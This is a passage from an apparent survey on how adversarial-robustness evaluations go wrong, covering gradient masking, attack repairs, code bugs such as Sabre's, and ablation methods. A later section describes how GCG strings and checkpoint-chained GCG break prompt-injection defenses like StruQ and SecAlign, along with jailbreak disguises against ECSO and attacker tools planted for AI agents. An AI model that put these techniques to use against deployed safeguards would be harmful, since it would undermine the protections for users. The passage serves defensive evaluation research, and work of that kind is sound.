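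Another defense switches off neurons at random, and attacking it required averaging the gradient over only ten samples per step. The researchers also had to fix a division by numbers close to zero, which had made the gradient explode. The original evaluation had used only one-step attacks, so it had at least three problems.

BPDA also works against some defenses with vanishing gradients. PixelDefend uses a generative model to make each image more typical of the training data before classifying it. The PixelDefend paper reported 46% accuracy and considered an attack on the whole system impractical. BPDA reduced accuracy to 9%. An attacker can also avoid computing a gradient through the defense by searching only among images that the defense would leave unchanged.

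That approach gave an incomplete answer for Defense-GAN, which replaces each input with the closest image its generator can produce. The researchers found adversarial examples among the generator's own images, which a perfect version of the defense would have left unchanged. The actual defense searches for the closest image imperfectly, and this changed the examples enough to make the attack fail. BPDA then succeeded on 45% of images. It may have failed on the other 55% because the defense is robust or because the attack's gradient still needs work, and the result doesn't show which.

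### Why a repair is also a test

BPDA, averaging and rescaled logits change only how the attack computes its gradient. The image the attack produces still goes through the complete defense, including the JPEG compression or random resizing. If the defense misclassifies it, the image is an adversarial example and the defense's weakness is real, however crude the gradient approximation.

The comparison isolates the effect of the gradient only if nothing else changes, but other things often do. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner note that BPDA usually needs more steps than an ordinary attack because each step is less accurate, and averaging over ten draws takes ten times as many gradient computations.

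The test is conclusive only if accuracy collapses, which shows that the old gradient was hiding adversarial examples. If accuracy holds, the model may be robust or the substitute may be poor. For some defenses, researchers found that using the smooth substitute in the forward pass as well as the backward pass made the attack many times weaker or useless, because the attack was then optimizing against a different model.

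### The Indicators of Attack Failure

Someone still has to suspect a bad gradient and choose the right repair. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) proposes six automatic checks, each linked to a fix, to make this more systematic.

| Indicator | What it measures | When it fires | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | Size of the gradient at the original image | It is zero, or computing it causes an error | BPDA |
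| Unstable predictions | How much the loss varies at 100 random points very close to the image | Average change of 10% or more | EoT |
| Silent success | Whether the search passed an adversarial example but returned a different, harmless image | This happens | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimization | Progress in the last 10 steps as a share of all progress | 1% or more | More steps or larger ones |
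| Transfer failure | Whether an image that fools a simplified copy of the model also fools the real one | It fools only the copy | Include the whole defense in the attack |
| Unconstrained attack failure | Whether the attack succeeds with no limit on the change | It fails | Change the loss |

The measure of instability is

V(x) = min( (1/100) Σᵢ |(L₀ − Lᵢ) / L₀|, 1 )

where L₀ is the loss at the original image and L₁ to L₁₀₀ are the losses at the random points around it.

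Investigators first check ten random images for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions, because running a full attack with a bad gradient wastes time. If even one image triggers either indicator, they apply BPDA or EoT. They then attack all the images, look for silent success, incomplete optimization and transfer failure, and repeat the attack on the affected images with the relevant fixes. If the attack still fails and none of these indicators is triggered, they try an attack without limits on ten images.

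Pintor and colleagues applied the method to seven defenses, using 100 test images for each. For defensive distillation, the gradients were unavailable and the unlimited attack failed on all ten images. When the attack used the logits directly, robust accuracy fell from 95% to 1%. The stability check did not flag the problem, because a saturated loss is flat and therefore stable. They also ran AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size, which left accuracy at 99% with cross-entropy and 0% with a loss computed from the logits.

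A defense called k-winners-take-all keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the image can alter which outputs survive, so the loss changes abruptly. Although the defense isn't random, averaging over slightly altered copies of the image still helps the attacker. An attack with 2,000 copies per step, more steps and corrected code reduced accuracy from 67% to 9%. Similar changes to the attack on a defense that applies random transformations to the image reduced accuracy from 32% to 0%.

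In both cases the researchers made all the changes together, so the results don't show how much of the drop came from fixing the gradient. The indicators do show that several problems were present at once. Some still detected problems for k-winners-take-all after the repairs, so even 9% may overstate its robustness.

The re-evaluation of Pang and colleagues' diverse group of models was a cleaner test, because only the checks for incomplete optimization and for the unlimited attack raised a warning. When Pintor and colleagues increased the number of steps from ten to 100, accuracy fell from 48% to 0%, which supports Tramèr and colleagues' suspicion that the original attacks had stopped too early. Pintor and colleagues also broke a previously unbroken detector that several of them had published in 2020, reducing its accuracy from 75% to 3%.

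### False alarms

A useful indicator must also not be triggered when an evaluation is sound. Pintor and colleagues included two such controls, an ordinary network with 0% robust accuracy and an adversarially trained one with 48%, and neither triggered any indicator. The ordinary network is a weak control, since a robust accuracy of 0% can't be an overestimate. A linear Android malware detector, which kept 58% accuracy against a tightly limited attack, is more informative, and it triggered no indicator either.

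Two or three sound evaluations are too few to estimate how often the indicators raise false alarms. The researchers also chose their thresholds by looking at the same models they used to demonstrate the method. This probably made little difference for unstable predictions, because the models that had them averaged 0.4 or more and the others were close to zero, so any threshold from 0.1 to 0.3 would have given the same results.

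The indicator for unconstrained attacks produced a more awkward result. When Pintor and colleagues applied AutoPGD to six published defenses that most researchers considered robust, it fired for all six. They concluded that all these evaluations were unreliable. Later measurements support this for one defense and make it doubtful for three others:

| Defense | Unlimited AutoPGD failures, by loss used | PGD accuracy at 8/255 | AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 |
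|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | 2 and 2 of 10 | 47.69% | 39.76% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 4 and 3 of 10 | 61.60% | 59.53% |
| Sehwag and colleagues | 4 and 4 of 10 | 59.53% | 57.14% |
| Wu and colleagues | 4 and 3 of 10 | 63.18% | 60.04% |

The accuracies come from Yu and colleagues. PGD overestimated the robustness of Ding and colleagues' defense by about eight points, which justifies the warning. For the other three, the overestimate was about two or three points, although the indicator was triggered on more images. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, also ran ordinary PGD without a limit against these three defenses and got 0% accuracy each time. So the failures that triggered the indicator probably came from AutoPGD's behavior without a limit. An unlimited search can get stuck in flat regions far outside the permitted bound. This is a fault in the attack,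 but it provides little evidence about how the attack performs at 8/255.

The warning matters more for the fifth defense, by Stutz and colleagues, because the unlimited attack failed on all ten images, while measured accuracy was 90%.

The same check can also miss a bad evaluation. When Gomes tested a defense called Feature Scatter, unlimited PGD reduced its accuracy to 0%, as it should. At 8/255, however, PGD left 67.5% accuracy and AutoAttack left 39%, so PGD had overstated the defense's robustness by more than 28 points. This undermines a claim in *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of defenses that compress and restore each image to remove an attacker's changes. The paper argues that if a model consistently fails at large values of ε, its robustness at small ones is more likely to be genuine.

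### Testing the gradient itself

*Keep It Real* also contains a better test, which replaces a defense's gradient with random noise. When the researchers did this to a defense based on one compression model, the attack did about as well as before, so the real gradient had carried hardly any useful information. A gradient that clearly beats noise passes this test but may still be poor, as in the models with imbalanced gradients.

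Another approach compares the computed gradient with a slope measured directly. The investigator moves the image slightly forward and backward in a random direction v and checks how much the loss changes:

v · ∇L(x) ≈ [L(x + ηv) − L(x − ηv)] / 2η

*DRIFT* (2025) ran this check on its own defense, with ten directions per image and three values of η. The two sides agreed closely, and the paper concluded that the defense's gradients were informative and unmasked. The check catches incorrect gradients well, but on a saturated model both sides are zero and agree perfectly. *DRIFT* covers that case by also reporting gradient sizes, which were neither tiny nor huge.

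A gradient can pass both checks and still mislead an attack. When Gomes plotted the loss along the gradient for several masked models, it rose sharply near the image and then fell again. The gradient was correct at the starting point but led only to a small bump in the loss. To detect this, Gomes measured the cosine of the angle between the direction of a one-step attack and the overall direction of ten-step PGD. A value near 1 means the first gradient already pointed the right way. At a perturbation size of 8/255, an adversarially trained network scored 0.72, Feature Scatter 0.48, and a badly masked network 0.07.

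Interpreting these scores requires a robust model of the same design for comparison, as Gomes acknowledges. The scores also can't replace an attack, because an undefended ResNet-18 scored 0.06, about the same as the badly masked network. The ResNet's gradients are just as unreliable over long distances, but its adversarial examples are so close to the original inputs that PGD finds them anyway.

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) found a similar limit in networks trained on small pictures of clothing. Two were adversarially trained, one at ε = 0.1 and the other at 0.2. Durgule recorded every step of PGD on 3,000 images per network. The loss curves and the agreement between successive gradients looked much alike in the two adversarially trained networks, although their robust accuracies differed substantially. The number of steps before the first mistake distinguished the networks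 better, but counting those steps is close to measuring robust accuracy itself.

Some papers still argue against gradient masking mainly on the grounds that its usual symptoms are absent. *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of an object detector called EMS-YOLO, reports that white-box attacks had strong effects and that adversarial examples made for other models had almost none. It treats this as inconsistent with obfuscated gradients and adds that longer attacks made steady progress. Both findings are reassuring, but flawed evaluations have passed the same checks, and the study left the full set of AutoAttack tests for future work.

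Some newer defenses use a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in many small steps, to clean each input before classification. *Auto-ART* describes research showing that earlier evaluations of these defenses computed the gradient through those steps incorrectly. It calls the detection of gradient masking "still evolving" and finds no single procedure that covers deterministic defenses, randomized defenses, models that accept several kinds of input, and AI agents.

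## How is a programming error shown to be the cause?

A defense can lose its gradient because of its design, as with JPEG compression, or because of a mistake in the code. To show that a coding mistake caused a result, an investigator corrects only the faulty line and reruns the evaluation. The clearest example is Sabre, a defense that filters noise out of an image before classifying it. IEEE S&P, a top computer security conference, accepted the paper for 2024.

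### Sabre's first two releases

Sabre's developers reported two results that no model can achieve. On MNIST, they reported 92.66% accuracy at ε = 0.5, although an attacker at that bound can turn every image gray, which limits any classifier to about 10%. In another test, accuracy was 83% on unaltered images and 94% under attack. They attributed the increase to the filter removing noise from the images. Carlini replied that leaving the images unaltered would then be a stronger attack than those in the paper.

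Figures like these prove that an evaluation contains an error, but they don't show where it is. Carlini gives another example from the previous year's conference, a defense that supposedly held attackers to about 30% success when they could change each pixel by up to 2.5. Pixel values range only from 0 to 1, so the attackers could change the image in any way they liked.

Sabre's code was public, so Carlini could look for the error. The evaluation ran the filter inside a BPDA wrapper, which made the attack compute its gradient as if the filter weren't there. The filter had a usable derivative, which the wrapper discarded. Carlini removed the wrapper by editing one line, and robust accuracy fell to 0%.

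The developers answered that their first release had been incomplete. They published a second version with a component that the paper had not described, which rounds pixel values to d decimal places:

d = max( min( −⌊log₁₀(1.25 ε)⌋ − 1, 1 ), 0 )

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down to a whole number. For MNIST at ε = 0.3, d is 0, so every pixel becomes either black or white. For color photographs at 8/255, d is 1, and pixels take the values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. As ε increases, d drops from 1 to 0 at ε = 0.08.

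Ordinary rounding has a zero gradient, so Sabre's developers used a rounding function with a slope, but the slope pointed the wrong way. Rounding works like a rising staircase, because a pixel that gets bright enough jumps to the next level. In Sabre's version, each tread tilted slightly downward. Suppose an attack needs to raise a pixel from 0.45 past 0.5 to turn it white. The downward tilt makes darkening the pixel appear to help. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so even a tiny tilt moves the pixel a full step in the wrong direction.

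Carlini fixed this by putting a BPDA wrapper around the rounding function, whereas the first correction had removed one. This was again a change to one line. The attack then treated the function's slope as 1, which is at least positive.

The reversed slope might also explain why accuracy rose under attack, since an attack that moves in the wrong direction can correct a model's mistakes. This is only a guess, and testing it would require the exact code that produced the 94%.

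### What was left on MNIST

After the second correction, the attack succeeded only 21% of the time on MNIST. The remaining robustness came from binarization, which rounds every pixel to black or white. When Carlini tested a model with binarization and none of Sabre's other components, the attack succeeded only 13% of the time, so the rest of Sabre made the model less robust.

Binarization works well on MNIST because most pixels in a handwritten digit are already close to black or white. If an attacker brightens a black pixel to 0.3, rounding turns it black again. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.3 can only flip pixels that start between 0.2 and 0.8, and a digit has few of those. When the model rounded to one decimal place instead, the attack succeeded every time.

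This protection would not support the paper's main claims. At ε = 0.5, the attacker can move any pixel to the midpoint between black and white. Photographs have many intermediate shades, so rounding them to black and white would destroy most of the picture. Rounding to one decimal place keeps the picture but protects little, because an attacker with a bound of 8/255 can push about 63% of pixel values into a neighboring level if the values are evenly spread.

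Correcting the attack showed how much robustness was left, but only the comparison with binarization showed where that robustness came from.

### The third and fourth releases

After the second break, the developers told Carlini that their fix needed another adjustment to work on CIFAR-10. Carlini emailed them six times over six weeks for details, then asked the conference's program chairs for help. He still hadn't received any when he published his account on May 6, 2024. The new code arrived about three weeks later. It changed around 300 lines of the repository, and the paper didn't describe these changes either. Carlini broke this version by disabling one line during the attack.

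Carlini also broke a fourth release, but he doesn't explain the cause in his paper. The result shows that the release failed, but not that the failure was related to the earlier bugs.

### When a code change is good evidence

The first Sabre correction is convincing partly because it is so small. Many corrections to other evaluations changed several things at once, but this one left only one possible cause. An edit should change only one behavior, and the number of lines is only a rough guide to this, since a single line can switch to a different attack with a different loss and more steps.

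The edit must also change the evaluation without changing the defense. Adding or removing a BPDA wrapper meets this condition. Investigators can check this by saving the adversarial images they find with the corrected code and running them through the original code. If the original code misclassifies them too, the attack did not succeed because the edit weakened the defense. This check matters more for Sabre's third release, because disabling a line could easily disable part of the defense. The line has to be active again when the model classifies the final images.

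Investigators should use the developers' own trained model where they can. Carlini had to train the CIFAR-10 model for the second round himself, which weakens that result because the developers could object that he trained it badly. Other people should also be able to repeat the test. Carlini published the first two corrections in a blog post, so anyone with the matching version of the repository can apply them.

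The uncorrected code should also reproduce the published figure. If it doesn't, the paper's results may have come from different code, and the correction explains only the results of the released code. Sabre's developers said that their first release was incomplete. If so, its faulty line explains why that release looked robust, but it may not explain the 92.66%.

### When developers respond by changing the defense

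Sabre's developers argued that they could leave the new component out of the paper because it wasn't fundamental to their method and conference papers have little space. Carlini accepts that research code contains bugs, especially after a cleanup for release. But he objected that if the component was unimportant, the first break still stood, and if the defense needed it, the paper should have described it. On MNIST, the comparison showed that the remaining robustness came from rounding, which the paper had left out.

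When developers change a defense after a break, the break still counts against the version that was attacked. The new version is a different defense and needs its own evaluation. A series of failed fixes is a good reason to expect the next one to fail, but it still has to be tested. Other researchers can't test it until the developers publish their code, and until then the fix doesn't rebut the break.

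### Attacks that discard their own successes

Sometimes the mistake is in the attack software, where it can affect every defense that researchers test with it. Pintor and colleagues found an error in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python libraries for adversarial attacks: CleverHans, ART, Foolbox and Torchattacks. Each library returned the last image of the search, even when an earlier one had fooled the model.

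An invented example with four images and a four-step search shows the effect. Each cell gives the model's answer after that step:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Counted if the last image is returned | Counted if any success is kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Fooled | Fooled |
| Image B | Right | Wrong | Right | Right | Robust | Fooled |
| Image C | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | Robust | Fooled |
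| Image D | Right | Right | Right | Right | Robust | Robust |

The faulty code gives a robust accuracy of 75%, but the correct figure is 25%. PGD brings the image back within ε after every step, so the altered versions of B and C that fooled the model were valid adversarial examples, but the search continued past them instead of keeping them.

The error is easy to test for because the corrected code can run the same search and save the best image. In Pintor and colleagues' test of k-winners-take-all, the defense whose loss changes abruptly, the search found an adversarial example and then lost it for 23% of images. Keeping those examples should alone have reduced robust accuracy from 67% to about 44%. The rest of the fall to 9% must have come from the other repairs, the averaging and the extra steps. The same error affected 12% of the programs in a test of a Windows malware detector.

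For the defense that transforms images at random, the error affected 33% of images, although the original evaluation had counted only 32% as robust. The first figure can exceed the second because a random defense may classify the same image correctly once and incorrectly the next time. For the same reason, keeping the best image from many attempts can make an attack look too strong, since one may succeed by luck. Investigators should run the chosen image through the defense several more times before counting it as a success.

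A related problem is that AutoAttack returns the original image when it finds no adversarial example. This is harmless when researchers attack a model directly. But if they attack a simplified copy and then try the resulting images on the real defense, some of those images will be unaltered.

Results obtained with a popular library can be correct even if the library contains an error. In Pintor and colleagues' two image-classifier controls, the search never lost an adversarial example. They sensibly recommend re-evaluating all the defenses tested with the faulty code, but many of the reported results may hardly change.

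Yu and colleagues also left out the sign function when they wrote their own version of PGD to test their 2019 detection defense, so the size of each step depended on the size of the gradient. Because the gradients were tiny, the attack barely changed the images. When Pintor and colleagues restored the sign function and doubled the number of steps to 100, robust accuracy fell from 77% to 1%. Because they made both changes together, the result doesn't show how much of the drop came from the missing sign function. They also tested only one of the defense's several detectors.

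### A mismatched prompt template

Errors like these also affect defenses for language models. StruQ and SecAlign defend against prompt injection by training a model to follow the user's instruction and ignore instructions inside the data it is given. Their developers tested them with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that searches for a string of characters that makes the model more likely to obey an instruction planted in the data.

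Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, got much higher attack success rates when they repeated these tests with the same 500 search steps:

| Defense and model | Originally reported | Repeated by Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| StruQ, Mistral-7B | 15% | 88% |
| StruQ, Llama-3-8B | 4% | 42% |
| SecAlign, Mistral-7B | 1% | 18% |
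| SecAlign, Llama-3-8B | 0% | 6% |

They then found that the original code used different prompt templates for the search and the final scoring. A prompt template is the fixed text that separates the instruction, the data and the model's answer. The code had therefore optimized each string for a prompt that the model never received in the final test.

Yang and colleagues write that this "likely" led to the low figures. Their caution is justified because the template wasn't the only difference. They had also trained their own copies of the defended models and used 50 randomly chosen examples. A better test would run the attack twice on the original models, once with the mismatch and once without.

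A later version of *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) gives 8% for the strongest attack tested on the Llama model. This is close to the repeated result, but it doesn't show that the template caused the earlier zero.

Even if it was, the error explains only a small part of SecAlign's apparent strength. Yang and colleagues also tried a stronger version of GCG that uses copies of the model saved during the defense's training. It starts with an early copy, which is easy to attack, and uses each successful string as the starting point for attacking the next one. On the Llama model, this attack succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 6% for ordinary GCG. Giving ordinary GCG the same number of steps didn't help much. So about six percentage points of SecAlign's apparent strength came from the template error and another 82 from the weak search.

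### A defense that received the plain request

While testing ECSO, a defense for models that accept both text and pictures, Zhang and colleagues found that an evaluation gave the defense the wrong version of the prompt. ECSO asks the model whether its first answer was harmful and, if so, has it write another from a caption of the picture. The attacks disguised each harmful request, for example as a programming task, and a real system would receive only the disguised version. But the reference code had a single field for the prompt, so it could not distinguish the original request from what the attacker sent, and ECSO's internal checks received the original.

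In the most extreme case, ECSO appeared to lower the attack success rate by 63 percentage points. When its checks received the disguised text, the reduction was 3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers had collected the two sets of results on different days, so they repeated four comparisons in a single run with the same disguised prompts. The gaps were still 23 to 49 points. This is strong evidence because only the text in ECSO's internal prompts changed.

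Zhang and colleagues then read the code of four other test programs and a widely used benchmark. Some stored the original request next to the disguised one, where a programmer could easily pick the wrong one. But they found no other published result that this mistake had inflated, and they describe it as a hazard rather than a widespread error.

### Bugs that change little, and bugs that help the attacker

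A real bug may have almost no effect on the result, so finding one does not show that it caused the failure. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026), a study of filters against disguised jailbreaks, describes a line-by-line check of its code before submission, which found that four attacks and two defenses differed from the published methods they were named after. The researchers corrected all six and repeated the 76 affected tests. Of 36 comparisons, 35 showed no statistically significant change, although tests of 100 prompts each could have missed small effects, and the strength of two claims did change.

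Errors can also make attacks look more successful than they are. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found such an error in Agent Security Bench, which tests whether planted text can make an AI agent use an attacker's tools. After the agent chose its tools, the benchmark added the attacker's tools and counted any use of them as a successful attack. Attacks on an undefended agent running on GPT-4o succeeded 73.58% of the time. When the researchers let the agent choose all its tools itself, from a list that still contained the attacker's, the rate fell to 9.25%.

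This kind of error can exaggerate a defense's benefit even if the defense works as described, because the benefit is measured against an undefended agent. Bhagwatkar and colleagues' defense, which removes suspicious instructions from tool outputs, reduced attack success on the uncorrected benchmark from 68.75% to 16.33%. An undefended agent on the corrected benchmark had a lower rate, 9.25%.

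## How is a failure traced to one part of a defense?

Correcting one line of code doesn't explain every failure. Many defenses combine several networks, random steps and a detector, and they can fail even when every part runs as intended. Investigators then have to find out which part made the defense look robust.

### Thirteen re-evaluations

Tramèr and colleagues analyzed thirteen defenses in much the same way. For each one, they read the paper for reasons the defense might still be vulnerable, then read the code. They formed a few hypotheses about the weakest part, tested them with quick attacks, and used each failed attack to plan the next. They made an attack more complicated only when a simpler one had failed, because a simple attack has fewer ways to go wrong. They also published the explanations they tried and rejected.

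One of the thirteen was a 2019 classifier by Li and colleagues with an unusual number of parts. For each possible class, a network converts the image into a probability distribution, from which the program draws ten random codes. Two more networks turn each code back into an image and a label. The program then scores the code with four terms:

score = −(image error) − (label error) + log p(code) − log q(code)

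The image error measures how far the rebuilt image is from the original, and the label error measures how badly the decoded label fits the class. The last two terms compare how likely the code is in general (p) with how likely it is for this image and class (q). The defense predicts the class with the best scores, and a detector rejects images whose class probabilities look unusual.

Tramèr and colleagues guessed that the four terms would not matter equally, so an attack could target just one. They also guessed that an attack that fooled the classifier would need only small changes to fool the detector.

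Running PGD for longer and drawing more codes achieved little. The researchers then tried random changes with thousands of restarts, and accuracy on MNIST fell below 50%. But when they submitted unaltered images several times in a row, the model got them wrong 5% to 10% of the time. The random attack had worked because it gave an erratic classifier thousands of chances to make a mistake, not because the model was sensitive to noise.

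Next they compared the four terms across classes and found that only the label error varied much. They aimed PGD at that term alone and used 100 codes per class instead of ten to steady the gradient. Accuracy fell below 5% on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the detector caught only 20% and 10% of the attacks, respectively. More codes had not helped when the attack used the full score, so targeting the label error alone probably made the difference. Repeating this attack with ten codes per class would show whether the extra codes mattered too.

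Minimizing the detector's statistic directly was slow and didn't work, but a simpler attack on CIFAR-10 fooled both the classifier and the detector every time. The classifier takes its input from an intermediate layer of a standard pretrained network, so the researchers altered each image until that layer's output matched the output for a picture of another class.

### Removing parts of a defense

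Investigators need an ablation to establish which part of a defense supplies its robustness, because finding a part to attack doesn't show this. ME-Net, another of the thirteen defenses Tramèr and colleagues tested, deletes random pixels, rebuilds the image from the rest and classifies the result. They repeated the original attack and got 35% robust accuracy, consistent with the ME-Net paper. When they averaged the gradient over 40 random deletions, robust accuracy fell to 15%.

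The researchers wondered why the attack didn't do better. It used BPDA, which assumed that deleting pixels and rebuilding the image left it roughly unchanged. They found that this was false, because the rebuilt image looked almost the same as the one with missing pixels. But restricting BPDA to the rebuilding step made the attack slightly worse, so the poor approximation didn't explain the remaining 15%.

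Finally, the researchers removed the deletion and rebuilding steps and attacked the classifier alone. They could not get its accuracy below 10%, although its developers had never trained it on adversarial examples. Much of the remaining robustness therefore seems to have come from training on damaged images, and damaging inputs at run time seems to have added little.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

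A more recent case needed both kinds of test. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed a defense with three parts:

- **Several resolutions.** The program makes copies of each image at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across. It adds random noise, shifts and small color changes, and stacks the copies into one input.
- **Predictions from inside the network.** An attack on the last layer usually leaves the earlier layers' answers intact, so the defense trains a small classifier on each layer and combines their predictions.
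- **CrossMax.** This is the rule for combining predictions. It subtracts each predictor's highest score from all of that predictor's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score from all the scores for that class. For each class, it keeps the median or, when combining layers, a score near the top, such as the third highest.

CrossMax is meant to stop an attacker from succeeding by strongly fooling a single predictor. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They measured this with AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 and did not use adversarial training.

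The same design could also make the gradient misleading. The final score for a class depends on only a few predictors at a time, and that set can change with every step of the attack. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe this as a cat-and-mouse game for the attacker and count it as an advantage.

*Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), by a group that included Carlini and Tramèr, re-evaluated the defense and plotted the loss around an image in three ways: with the randomness on, with one random draw fixed, and averaged over many draws. With the randomness on, two nearly identical images get different noise and shifts, so the loss can jump between them. Fixing one draw removes those jumps, so any remaining roughness must come from the network or from CrossMax. But an attack tuned to one draw may fail on the next. Averaging over many draws, as EoT does during an attack, smooths the loss without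 tying the attack to a single draw.

The group then replaced CrossMax with a plain mean, which made the model much easier to attack. CrossMax might have made the model robust, or it might have hidden the gradient, in which case the full defense was just as vulnerable as the version with the mean.

To test whether CrossMax supplied the robustness, the group attacked a version that used the mean instead and ran the resulting images through the full defense. If CrossMax supplied the robustness, the full defense should have classified the images correctly. They fooled it too, so it had adversarial examples that the earlier attack had missed. Images that fooled only the simplified version would not have settled the question.

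Fort and Lakshminarayanan had tried a similar replacement and drawn the opposite conclusion. On a CIFAR-100 model with light adversarial training, they replaced only CrossMax's last step with a mean, and accuracy under attack fell from 57.81% to 39.06%. They expected a larger drop if CrossMax had been accidentally masking gradients, so they took the result as evidence against masking. But their model still had random inputs, and if those also hid the gradient, changing CrossMax alone may have revealed little.

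### The CIFAR-10 sequence

*Gradient Masking All-at-Once* built up its attack in stages, with changes that included replacing CrossMax with a mean and averaging over the randomness. It tested each stage on 100 CIFAR-10 images. An error in the paper's first version let the attack exceed the perturbation bound, and the figures were later corrected.

| Attack | Robust accuracy | Further drop, in points |
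|---|---|---|
| Standard attack | 61.8% | |
| With one change | 54.0% | 7.8 |
| With two changes | 32.6% | 21.4 |
| With three changes | 27.5% | 5.1 |
| With four changes | 11.3% | 16.2 |

The last row refutes the claim of 61.8% for this model, but the result may not apply to every version of the defense. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) objects that the group attacked a demonstration model from a public notebook. He reports that a larger model kept over 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under attacks that respected the bound. This figure, which he calls preliminary, is still well below the 46% originally reported for a model of that kind.

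Each drop in the right-hand column depends on which changes came before it, so the column doesn't show each cause's share of the false robustness. The second change produced a drop of 21.4 points and the third only 5.1, but the third might have produced the largest drop if the group had made it first.

### Why the order matters

In an invented example, an attack leaves a defense with 60% accuracy, and investigators can replace CrossMax with a mean, average the gradient over random draws, or do both.

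| Robust accuracy (invented) | With CrossMax | With a mean |
|---|---|---|
| One random draw per step | 60% | 50% |
| Average over many draws | 40% | 10% |

Together the changes lower accuracy by 50 points. If the investigators start with the mean, they attribute 10 points to it and 40 to averaging. If they start with averaging, they attribute 20 points to it and 30 to the mean. Both calculations are correct, but the order determines which change appears to matter more.

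One way to settle on a single number is to average each change's contribution over all possible orders. This average is the Shapley value, after the economist Lloyd Shapley, who devised it for dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members. For the invented example:

mean: ½ (60 − 50) + ½ (40 − 10) = 20 points

averaging: ½ (60 − 40) + ½ (50 − 10) = 30 points

The two shares always add up to the total drop, but they don't show how much of it occurs only when the changes are combined. On their own, the changes lower accuracy by 10 and 20 points, so another 20 points appear only when the investigators make both. The Shapley value splits those 20 points equally by convention, so the equal split is not a finding about the defense. Two changes that worked independently and lowered accuracy by 20 and 30 points would get the same shares. It is therefore better to publish the whole grid and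 treat the Shapley values as a summary.

The same problem affects claims about how much each part of a defense helps. Fort and Lakshminarayanan credited about 40 points of their CIFAR-10 result to the multi-resolution input, another 10 to combining layers and another 20 to combining three models. Their own results also allow the last two to be added in the other order:

| CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack | One model | Three models combined |
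|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 41.44% | 67.97% |
| Layers combined | 53.12% | 71.88% |

Combining layers adds about 12 points to a single model but only about 4 when three models are already combined. The Shapley value, which averages these two gains, would be about 8. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the top right figure in the grid combines three stages of one training run and the one below it combines separate runs. Each figure also comes from only 128 images, so a gain of 4 points is about five images.

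A more basic problem is that AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of this kind of defense, so some of the apparent robustness that the grid divides up was gradient masking. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's test of CrossMax's two subtractions has the same weakness. At ε = 4/255, accuracy was 4% with neither subtraction, 4% with only the one per predictor and 0% with only the one per class. With both it was 22%, but only when the subtraction per predictor came first. This strong interaction could mean that the two subtractions together make the model more robust or that they hide the gradient better.

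### The missing runs

Four changes to an attack, each on or off, give 2⁴ = 16 combinations. The published CIFAR-10 sequence covers five of them, so calculating Shapley values would take eleven more runs. All sixteen should use the same images, and because the defense is random, each run should be repeated with different random draws. The researchers should also publish the result for each image. On 100 images, a drop of 5.1 points is about five images, and readers can't tell how reliable that is without knowing how often the result for the same image changes between repeats.

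Some combinations of changes may make no sense, for example if one change only adjusts a setting that another introduces. Investigators can treat such changes as a single change.

Those sixteen runs would explain the original evaluation. Researchers would need an ablation to find out whether the resolutions, the layers or CrossMax provide the last 11.3%. With three parts, they would have to attack eight versions of the defense, one for each combination of parts, using the strongest attack suited to each version. Using the same attack on all eight could repeat the original mistake, because a version might do well only because that attack can't get a useful gradient from it.

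### Why interpretable gradients looked convincing

Fort and Lakshminarayanan had another reason to trust their defense. The image changes that fool an ordinary classifier usually look like noise, but attacks on their model added recognizable features, such as an extra edge that divided a pear into two apples. They proposed that a model whose adversarial examples look meaningful to people will also be robust.

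Earlier research made this plausible. Adversarially trained models were already known to have interpretable gradients when Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found them in models made robust by a different method, randomized smoothing. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, then trained models directly to have such gradients, without any adversarial examples, and the models became more robust. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues also listed a defense's interpretability among their reasons for thinking that a better attack would not lower its accuracy much further.

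But a model can have interpretable gradients without being robust, even if every robust model has them. *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* cites Ganz and colleagues for this point, although their experiments suggest that models with interpretable gradients do tend to be robust. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) supports the point better. It found interpretable gradients in models that were adversarially trained with only very small changes and were not highly robust.

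A proposed explanation for these gradients also suggests why they are weak evidence. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, distinguish changes that keep an image realistic from changes that don't. They argue that gradients look meaningful when a model responds relatively little to unrealistic changes, which they measure with a ratio:

E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²]

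Here f is the model's output for one class, u is random noise, and u_off is the part of the noise that makes the image unrealistic. A low ratio shows that the model reacts less to unrealistic changes than to noise in general, but it doesn't limit how strongly the model reacts overall. If every response became ten times larger, the ratio would stay the same, but a much smaller change could alter the answer.

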